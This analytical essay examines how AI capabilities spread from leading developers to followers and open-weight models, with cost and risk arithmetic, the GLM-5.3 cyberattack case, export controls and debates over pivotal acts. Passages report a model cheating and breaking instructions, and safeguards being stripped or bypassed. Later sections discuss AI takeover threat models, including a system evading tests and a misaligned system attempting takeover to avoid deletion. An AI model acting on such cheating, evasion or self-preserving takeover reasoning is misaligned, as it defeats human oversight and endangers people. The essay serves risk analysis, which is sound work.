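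Published research saves followers from repeating failed experiments, but leading developers now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mostly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees changing jobs.

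A rival company, a government or a large terrorist group that stole a model's weights would pay nothing to train the model and would need only enough computers to run it.

### Access and performance

When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. The same algorithm that lets a university train last year's best model also lets the richest company train a better one. So capabilities spread, but the biggest spenders keep finding new ones, including dangerous ones, first.

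The table shows how far the cost of reaching a fixed capability could diverge from the cost of the leading training run. Both are assumed to be $10 billion today. The threefold yearly fall is the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for better algorithms alone, and the 4.2-fold fall adds chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years. The last column assumes that the cost of the leading training run grows by about half each year, as AI companies' investment did between 2013 and 2021.

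| Years from now | Today's capability, if its cost falls 3-fold a year | Today's capability, if its cost falls 4.2-fold a year | Leading training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $3.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $560 million | $23 billion |
| 3 | $370 million | $130 million | $36 billion |
| 4 | $120 million | $31 million | $55 billion |

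As a rough guess, a few dozen companies and governments could spend $10 billion on one training run, and perhaps ten could spend $55 billion. Thousands could pay $120 million, including most national governments and the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. Far fewer would have the engineers and chips, or want to try. Still, if one in a hundred of those thousands went ahead, there would be dozens of new developers at a level that only a few can reach today.

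The leaders also lose their advantage eventually if a task has a ceiling, a point beyond which further improvement makes no practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits were already over 99% accurate in the early 2000s, and better ones since then have given nobody much advantage. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. A model that can already guide someone through every step of making a weapon can't become much more dangerous in that respect, so a leader with a better model would have no advantage over a follower at that task.

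The same arithmetic shows how far behind a follower would be if money were the only difference. If the leader spent *k* times as much as the follower can, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then:

**delay in years = ln *k* / ln *r***

If the cost falls threefold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 2.1 years behind. To be only four months behind, it would have to spend about 70% as much as the leader.

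### How far behind the followers are

Few developers are at the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. The market for open models is much more crowded, but only 23 of the 324 open models tracked by *How far behind is open-source AI?* beat every open model before them.

Another way to measure the spread is to count the developers that have trained a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the European Union later used in its AI Act to identify models that might pose systemic risks. The number of developers that have ever passed a fixed threshold can only rise, so it is a poor measure of how many are at the frontier. It also misses developers that reach the same capability with less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability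 that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

Measuring the delay between leaders and followers avoids both problems. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Several leading open-weight models were between two and six months behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

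The delay also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a ban on open weights only in the United States would have left the stronger Chinese model available.

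*Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by longer in some abilities than in others. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached half a year or more earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a longer delay on tests whose questions aren't public.

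| What the researchers compared | Delay behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Assembling furniture from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
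| Nine public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. Practising on published questions can't prepare a model for a real attempt to take over the world, so the longer delay may be the better guide to catastrophic risk. But even ten months is much shorter than the 2.1 years that a tenfold difference in budget would cause by itself. The strongest followers must be spending nearly as much as the leaders, or saving a great deal through shortcuts.

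Studies disagree about whether the delay is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that, on one index, it fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was shortest around January 2025. Part of the reason may be that a single release can change the apparent trend. DeepSeek released V3 and then R1 within a few weeks, but V3 matched a closed model almost ten months old, whereas R1 was only about four months behind.

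Mozilla found that open models were catching up on a different measure, the length of task they can complete. This length, given as the time the task takes a person, was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could still handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but if both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. This extrapolation is doubtful, because followers that rely on copying the leaders should slow down as they get close.

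More people can run a strong model than can train one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the best closed models. If that continues, anyone with a good graphics card may be able to run a system that only a few companies could have built the year before.

### Whether the leaders are pulling away

The measured delays leave out models that the leaders haven't released. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public model, a follower three months behind the best public model is six months behind the leader.

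METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this hidden gap may be growing. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. He adds that the public models alone could instead be explained by a one-time jump in progress, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

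METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. A company whose own models speed up its research has an advantage that followers with weaker models can't match. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories might also use user feedback to pull ahead in at least one technical area.

danielms links to METR's assessment in support of the claim that the frontier's lead in AI research is probably widening. But METR studied one leader and didn't measure any follower's progress. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other laboratories' models.

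nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the full benefit of the same technique about a year later. On that explanation, Anthropic's acceleration would itself be an example of diffusion, and other followers could expect the same gain.

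*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen computer code after the first stage of training. Their prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) replied that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make this stage of training bigger, and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump was a one-time gain and wouldn't keep widening the lead.

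Followers might also copy the speed-up that AI provides. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress accelerated even though its training computation didn't grow faster. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. A follower with a model as good as Anthropic's might therefore speed up too, even with fewer chips. But Davidson thinks computing power could later cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which would favour the companies with the most chips.

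Whether a gap is widening can also depend on the unit. Epoch AI put open models four months behind closed models, or 8 points on its index, so closed models were gaining about 2 points a month. If closed models doubled their pace and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. If the gap stayed at 8 points, the delay would shrink to two months. Points measure how much stronger the leading system is, while months measure how long people have to prepare before others reach the same level. The lead could therefore grow in points while the time to prepare shrinks.

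The most important gap may also become harder to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Yudkowsky's two years

In 2022, Yudkowsky expected five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Nobody can test this directly, but general ability has spread faster. Moonshot and Amazon were within about six months of the leading public model in December 2026. If the three other providers of closed models were no further behind, five developers were within about six months of the leader, a quarter of the time Yudkowsky allowed.

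The comparison is imperfect because a system able to destroy the world may need far more computation than today's models. The leading developers may also refuse to sell access to it, which would leave followers with no outputs to train on. Either would lengthen the delay, while theft or a published breakthrough would shorten it. On present evidence, two years seems more likely to overestimate the delay than to underestimate it.

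Faster algorithmic progress could also raise the number of actors well beyond five. If AI doubled the pace of that progress and everyone eventually learned the new methods, the threefold yearly fall in cost would become ninefold. A capability that costs $10 billion today would cost about $1.5 million in four years. If the leaders kept the methods secret, they would pull further ahead and the cost for everyone else would fall more slowly.

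### When diffusion adds critical attempts

More developers reaching a given level of capability doesn't always mean more critical attempts, because a system that could once have caused an irreversible catastrophe may no longer be able to once defences have caught up.

Suppose one developer reaches a dangerous level today, and the total rises to five after six months, ten after a year and forty after two years. Each developer makes one attempt when it reaches that level. An attempt made before defences catch up carries an independent 1% risk, and later attempts carry none.

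| When defences catch up | Critical attempts | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second developer arrives | 1 | 1% |
| After six months | 5 | 4.9% |
| After a year | 10 | 9.6% |
| After two years | 40 | 33% |

If the capability spread twice as fast, forty attempts instead of ten would happen before defences that took a year were ready. Halving the time society needs to prepare therefore reduces the total as much as doubling the time followers need to catch up.

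Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses fairly little concern about diffusion because it puts closed models about six months ahead and expects that, if aligned, they can use that time to warn people and prepare. But it also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and the lead is much less reassuring if the closed models aren't aligned.

How long a level of capability stays critical depends on the danger. To take over, a misaligned system has to overcome everyone else, including people with stronger AI. A system that could do this at one point may be too weak two years later, when many of its opponents have better AI.

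Biological weapons may stay dangerous for longer. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Specialised models can also need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so many actors could be able to build a dangerous tool of this kind as soon as anyone knows how.

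Software falls in between, because defenders can repair a flaw, but the repair may reveal it to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker with a model half a year behind the frontier can therefore do harm if defenders take weeks to deliver the fix for a flaw, even if they found it quickly.

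The leading developers also keep advancing, so defenders have to prepare for a new level before they have finished with the last. If the leaders reached a new dangerous level every six months and each level stayed critical for a year, the pattern in the table would produce about twenty critical attempts a year, with a yearly risk of 18%. If defences shortened that critical period to six months, there would be ten attempts a year and a risk of 9.6%. If only the first developer ever reached each level, there would be two attempts a year and a risk of 2%.

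## What releasing model weights does to the number of attempts

When a follower catches up with a leader, one more organisation has a dangerous capability. If the follower then publishes its model's weights, everyone with suitable computers has that capability too. How many attempts this adds depends on whether the danger comes from the model or from the people who use it.

### What a developer gives up

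A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, close accounts, fix weak safeguards and switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. People can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

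A developer that finds a fault after releasing a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the correction. Publishing a correction may be good enough for accidents, since most users have no reason to keep a faulty model. It does little against misuse, because the people the correction is meant to stop are the ones who most want to keep the old version.

Downloaded weights still include one safeguard, the model's training to refuse harmful requests. But users can remove this training, often easily, according to AISI. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's own tests of recent open-weight models.

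Catching failures also offers less protection once a model's weights are released, because nobody can shut down every copy after one of them makes a serious attempt to take control.

### One model, a million users

All copies of a model share its weights, so for accidents with misaligned AI, a million copies count as roughly one attempt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing company Irregular caught a model from the Chinese company Z.ai cheating and breaking instructions. Every unmodified copy presumably has the same tendency. More copies give the fault more opportunities to do damage, but they don't make the fault more likely to exist.

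Users can also retrain an open-weight model, and each retrained version might go wrong in its own way. If people made 500 versions and each had an independent 0.01% chance of becoming catastrophically misaligned, the chance that at least one would do so is 4.9%. The risk of accidents therefore depends on the number of substantially different versions, which is far smaller than the number of copies but larger than one.

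Misuse is different because users have their own intentions even when they run copies of the same weights. A million users are therefore close to a million separate chances that someone wants to cause a catastrophe and succeeds. The table applies the cumulative risk formula to users instead of developers.

| Chance that a given user causes a catastrophe | 100,000 users | 1 million users | 10 million users |
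|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

If one user in a million wants to kill as many people as possible and would succeed one time in ten, the average chance of success per user is one in ten million. A million users would include one such person on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 9.5%. Nearly all users would be harmless, so studying typical users would show almost nothing about the danger.

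Nobody knows the true chance per user. The total risk also depends on whether the users' chances are independent, and they may not be, because all of them depend on the same model. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the model is good enough to help with a catastrophic attack, in which case each user has a one in 100,000 chance of causing one. If the model isn't good enough, no user can cause one. The average chance per user is still one in a million, but the total risk for a million users is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if their chances were independent. The developer could therefore remove much of the uncertainty by testing what the model can do before publishing it.

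Closed models have millions of users too, so the same arithmetic applies to them, but a closed developer can lower the chance per user after launch. Safeguards that stopped 99 out of 100 malicious users would reduce a 63% risk to 1%, while safeguards that stopped only half would reduce it to 39%.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

The best-documented recent case concerns cyberattacks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in April considered too capable for general release (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

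In a test called ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview each tried 410 times to turn known software flaws into complete working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. In a second test, described in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, never did. An expert working with GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a popular web browser within a day, spending less than an hour of attention on the work. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

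GLM-5.3 and the Claude models differed most in their safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other developers published versions with the refusals removed. Blanco cites The Decoder's caution that the safeguard tests ran no code. They measured how willing the model was to help, so they don't show whether the attacks would have worked.

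Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and cheap open ones compete with them. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, on tasks that both could solve reliably. How alarming the result looks also depends on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well behind Anthropic's best model, the newer Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%. Still, Mythos Preview is a reasonable comparison for deciding whether a model is dangerous to publish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sells no models, also judged GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks.

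Z.ai has interests of its own, since 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and operations by mid-September, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). The article carried no reply from Z.ai to Anthropic's report, but it repeated the company's August description of its three layers of protection: screening requests, checking the purpose of a task while the model worked, and training the model to refuse. Z.ai said in August that only the refusal training would still work once the weights were public. The two companies therefore largely agree about which protections are lost when weights are released, but disagree about whether refusal training is enough.

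A hacked browser isn't an irreversible catastrophe, and nothing in these tests suggests that GLM-5.3 could cause one. The case is useful because a future model that could cause one would lose the same safeguards when its weights were released.

### How much an open release adds

Defenders of open models object that counting every harmful use of one as extra risk is misleading, since some attackers would have managed without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument systematically in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted researchers to consider existing threats and defences and measure *marginal risk*, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They argued that the research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks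 and biological weapons.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out in June, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. An attacker who could get around a closed model's safeguards therefore gained little capability from GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was a bigger advance, but OpenAI had already publicly released GPT-5.5, a closed model comparable to Mythos Preview. If that comparison holds, most of what GLM-5.3 added for attackers was the lack of effective safeguards, and its marginal risk depends on how well closed models' safeguards work in practice.

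Keeping a model closed doesn't always prevent misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the disclosure that people had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Lambert argued in early October that, according to public information, most documented attacks involving AI used closed models. Blanco reports that Lambert found no serious attack publicly tied to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert inferred that if Mythos had accidentally become an open model, there would have been more incidents than before, but the world would have been more or less all right.

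This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a release caused one serious attack every six months on average, there would still be an 85% chance of none in the first month. Attacks with open models are also harder to trace. The developer of a closed model can search its records, identify the attacker and publish a report, but someone who runs an open model on their own hardware leaves the developer no such records. The public count therefore probably understates the share of attacks that involve open models. Lambert himself expects the true answer to take years. The wave of software vulnerabilities later in October led him to ask whether he had been wrong, though a rise in known flaws doesn't show that open models caused it.

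Weights alone don't make someone a capable attacker. In an earlier essay, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert argued that people also need the computing power and tools to use them. Computing power seems to be the smaller obstacle. AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and estimates that a full-length run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, even though the network had no active defenders. Skill may be a bigger obstacle. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks attackers can't yet use AI on as large a scale as they want to. Better models could lower that obstacle by doing more of the skilled work.

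Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can mislead when releases are only assessed one at a time. Suppose a million users of existing models each have a one in ten million chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. A new release raises each user's chance by half, and the total rises to 14%. Its developer can fairly say that it added only about four percentage points. If four more releases each do the same and defences don't improve, the total reaches 53%, although no single release added more than 14 points. Someone therefore has to compare the latest model with those available several releases ago, as well as with its nearest rival.

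Open release also has benefits that a count of attempts leaves out. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, which AISI does for some of its own safety work. Users can keep their data private and rely on a model that no company can change or withdraw. Defenders sometimes need open models too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company turned to GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused requests from a team that wanted help with its own security. Closed developers could partly fix this by giving verified defenders fuller access, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. But small firms and foreign ones may not be approved, and companies would still decide who is. People who mainly fear concentrated power may therefore prefer open weights even if they reduce safety somewhat.

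The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides said in advance what they expected to happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, does this with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. It also examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. Distributors can refuse to host a model whose safeguards someone has removed. This wouldn't recall existing copies, but fewer people would come across one. A determined terrorist might find a copy anyway, so the risk would fall proportionally less than the number of users.

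### Filtering, delay and export controls

The most direct remedy is to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Some researchers are training models without harmful data, according to the news article *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). This is probably hard for cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and most developers want models that can program.

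Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and ordinary users rarely need it, as in some parts of biology. Even then, a user with the right data could teach the model what its developer left out. Some researchers are trying to build models that resist this kind of change, but according to a recent preprint mentioned in the same news article, no current approach withstands every attempt.

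A developer can also release a model in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. This is progress, because testing before publication is the last chance to catch a failure while the developer can still act on it, but it only helps if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

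Two weeks is also short compared with the time defenders need. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and somebody has to repair each one and get the repair to users. Suppose defences take a year to prepare, and misuse of a published model carries a 1% risk each month until they are ready. Publishing immediately carries a total risk of 11.4%. Waiting two weeks lowers it to 10.9%, and waiting six months lowers it to 5.9%.

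Tying the delay to the state of the defences would make more sense than setting a date. A model that finds software flaws could become public once defenders had used an equally strong model to repair the most important systems. A model that helped people design biological weapons might have to stay closed for many years, since vaccines and treatments take much longer than software updates. The main difficulty is that a single optimistic developer can end the wait for everyone by publishing an equally capable model.

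Governments could try to make developers wait. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). SecureWorld's *Alert* says the company complied within hours, and that about two weeks later the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

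The order worked quickly because the models were closed. It could not restrict GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published the same month, and SecureWorld argues that this release changed how the strategy of restricting Mythos should be viewed. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best American models on CAISI's broader tests, so the restriction may still have denied attackers some capability, but GLM-5.3 followed within about two months.

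Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points. With open weights, governments have to act before publication. The United States could require a licence before an American company publishes a dangerous model, though this would leave the stronger Chinese models available. It could also restrict the chips that foreign developers need for training, which might delay their next model. Neither measure would affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

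## Whether one aligned success ends the danger

If a developer builds the first system able to disempower humanity and it turns out to be aligned, that alone doesn't make anyone else's system safer. A rival that builds a similar system six months later with worse methods takes the same risk it would have taken otherwise, unless the first system or its owners change something in the meantime.

How much they have to change depends on how many attempts follow. The table assumes independent attempts, each with a 5% risk unless the first success lowers it.

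| Attempts in all | Success changes nothing | Later risks fall tenfold | Later risks fall a hundredfold | No later attempt is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 5.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 42% | 9.6% | 5% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 65% | 14% | 5% |

If the first aligned success cuts the risk of each later attempt tenfold, the total risk across twenty attempts falls sharply. But two hundred attempts at the reduced risk are about as dangerous as twenty at the original risk, so if the capability keeps spreading, the additional attempts eventually cancel the benefit. The first success ends the danger only if it stops later attempts or keeps making them safer.

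It could do this in four ways:

- It prevents others from building dangerous systems. This takes power over every capable developer, including those in other countries.
- It keeps a lasting lead. The leader has to stay ahead despite the time it spends on safety, protect its weights from theft, and be able to contain whatever its rivals build.
- It strengthens the world's defences until a later misaligned system couldn't win. The defences have to be ready before followers arrive, and they have to work against systems stronger than the first.
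- Its developers share an alignment method that everyone can afford. The method has to work on other developers' models, and those developers have to use it.

### Stopping everyone else

In the sixth point of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that whoever first aligns an AGI must use it for a pivotal act while there are few or no rivals. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would need.

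His seventh point is that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other developer. If a weak tool could stop them, people could use it today without waiting for AGI. They can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. An AI that posted well-informed arguments on social media would be fairly safe, but rival laboratories would carry on. An AI able to destroy the world's GPUs would stop them, but it could also kill everyone if it were misaligned, so on this argument the pivotal act is itself a critical attempt.

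Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could perform a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the risk of leaving other developers alone. Suppose nine rivals would each make one independent attempt. If each attempt had a 90% risk of catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain, and even cutting the risk per attempt to 9% would leave a 57% chance of one. If each attempt had a 3% risk, the total risk would be 24%, and a pivotal act with a risk near 50% would be much worse than doing nothing.

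In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that one of the other AGI projects will probably cause extinction if the world lets them all continue. But he doesn't think the first successful laboratory should therefore shut the others down by force, and he thinks that even planning to do so is harmful. The laboratory would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and they would find it hard to work with outsiders or, as the team grew, to trust one another. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who left, fear for their own safety and hurry to finish first. Once the laboratory had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use the system before anyone could react. In the race model of Armstrong et al., greater enmity between teams makes them less careful, which supports part of this worry.

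Critch agrees that humanity should be able to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to build that ability. He expects the companies to develop surprising capabilities before AGI. They could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate the technology. One reader replied that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. People who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations or any similar body.

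Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives an example of what many institutions could do together. Different countries and companies would each contribute to making the internet far more secure and building a network of devices that used electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. Another reader argued that any system complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack.

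Yudkowsky is right that stopping a determined developer takes force, whoever does it. Still, rivals have less to fear from a law that many governments have publicly agreed to than from a competitor's private plan. He and Soares now want such a law, and they think governments could enforce it by controlling chips, without using AGI. This suggests that political agreement could replace much of the dangerous technical power, though it doesn't refute his seventh point, which concerns what one group can do against the wishes of the others. Critch's hope that evidence would bring in outsiders has partly come true, since the US government now has an accord with six AI companies. However, the accord is voluntary and doesn't prevent anyone from training a stronger model.

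A pivotal act also has to reach every competitor. The Stuxnet computer worm targeted one kind of machine at known sites in Iran and destroyed perhaps a tenth of the country's centrifuges. An AGI might do far better, but a single surviving project could start again.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first group to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. It assumes that the first AGIs will follow orders and be able to improve themselves. As more people acquire one, somebody vicious may eventually order theirs to attack first. A reader's comment on the post points out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either taking control of the world forever or preventing any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier, and it would leave time to set up something more legitimate, though the danger would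 return if nobody did.

### Staying ahead, and the leader's next system

A leader might instead keep its lead without attacking anyone. One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested that the first safe project could use its advantages in research and business to grow faster than its rivals, but conceded that less cautious projects might overtake it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, which is a long lead by recent standards. If it needs fourteen months for each generation because of safety work, and a rival needs twelve, the rival catches up after three generations. The leader can avoid this only if its aligned AI speeds up its research more than caution slows it down.

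Even a developer with a permanent lead still faces danger from its own work. Its next system will be stronger than the one it aligned, so building that system is another critical attempt. The old methods might not work on the new system, for example because it can recognise and evade tests that would have caught its predecessor. A developer with no rivals that trained a new generation every six months would make twenty attempts in ten years. If each attempt carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be 64%, the same as for twenty developers making one attempt each.

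The aligned system could do much of the research needed to align its successor. If this cut every later risk to a tenth, the total risk would fall to 14%. But nobody has yet used AI to align a system far more capable than people, and the more of the work AI does, the harder it is for people to check. A mistake might also pass from one system to its successor.

A developer without rivals would at least be free to stop. If it stopped after five generations, the total risk would be 23% without the tenfold cut and 6.9% with it. It would have to give up the benefits of the sixth generation, which could be large.

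### Whether attack or defence gains more

If the first aligned system made the world much harder to attack, later systems could still be misaligned, but their takeover attempts would fail. Whether it could do this depends largely on who gains more from equally capable AI, attackers or defenders.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Destroying things may be easier than protecting them, defenders have limited resources, and people may not trust even a good AGI with the powers it needs. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The only feasible solutions may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing all AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct.

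One commenter who replied to Critch asks why attackers should have such a large advantage. A safe AGI would have a head start, and it could help produce vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any system that tried to hurt many people, and help rivals reach compromises.

How long the head start has to be depends on how fast the defenders grow stronger. Suppose their strength doubles every *d* months, a follower's system grows in the same way but some months later, and an attacker can win with 1/*k* of the defenders' strength. The defenders are safe only if:

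**lead > *d* × log₂ *k***

| Share of the defenders' strength an attacker needs | Lead needed, if strength doubles every 3 months | Lead needed, if strength doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 months | 1 year |
| One tenth | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| One hundredth | 20 months | 6.6 years |

If defenders doubled in strength every three months, a follower six months behind would face defenders four times as strong as itself, but only 1.4 times as strong if the doubling took a year. So a lead of a few months could be enough if aligned AI was changing the world very quickly, and nearly useless if the change was slow. Nobody can measure strength this precisely, and *k* surely differs between kinds of attack. It may be very large for an engineered virus, because a small group could release one against the whole world.

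A misaligned system might also act before it was strong enough to be likely to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that expects its developer to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. Such early attempts would be easier to stop, and people could learn from them, but the defences would have to be ready sooner.

### What the evidence from software shows

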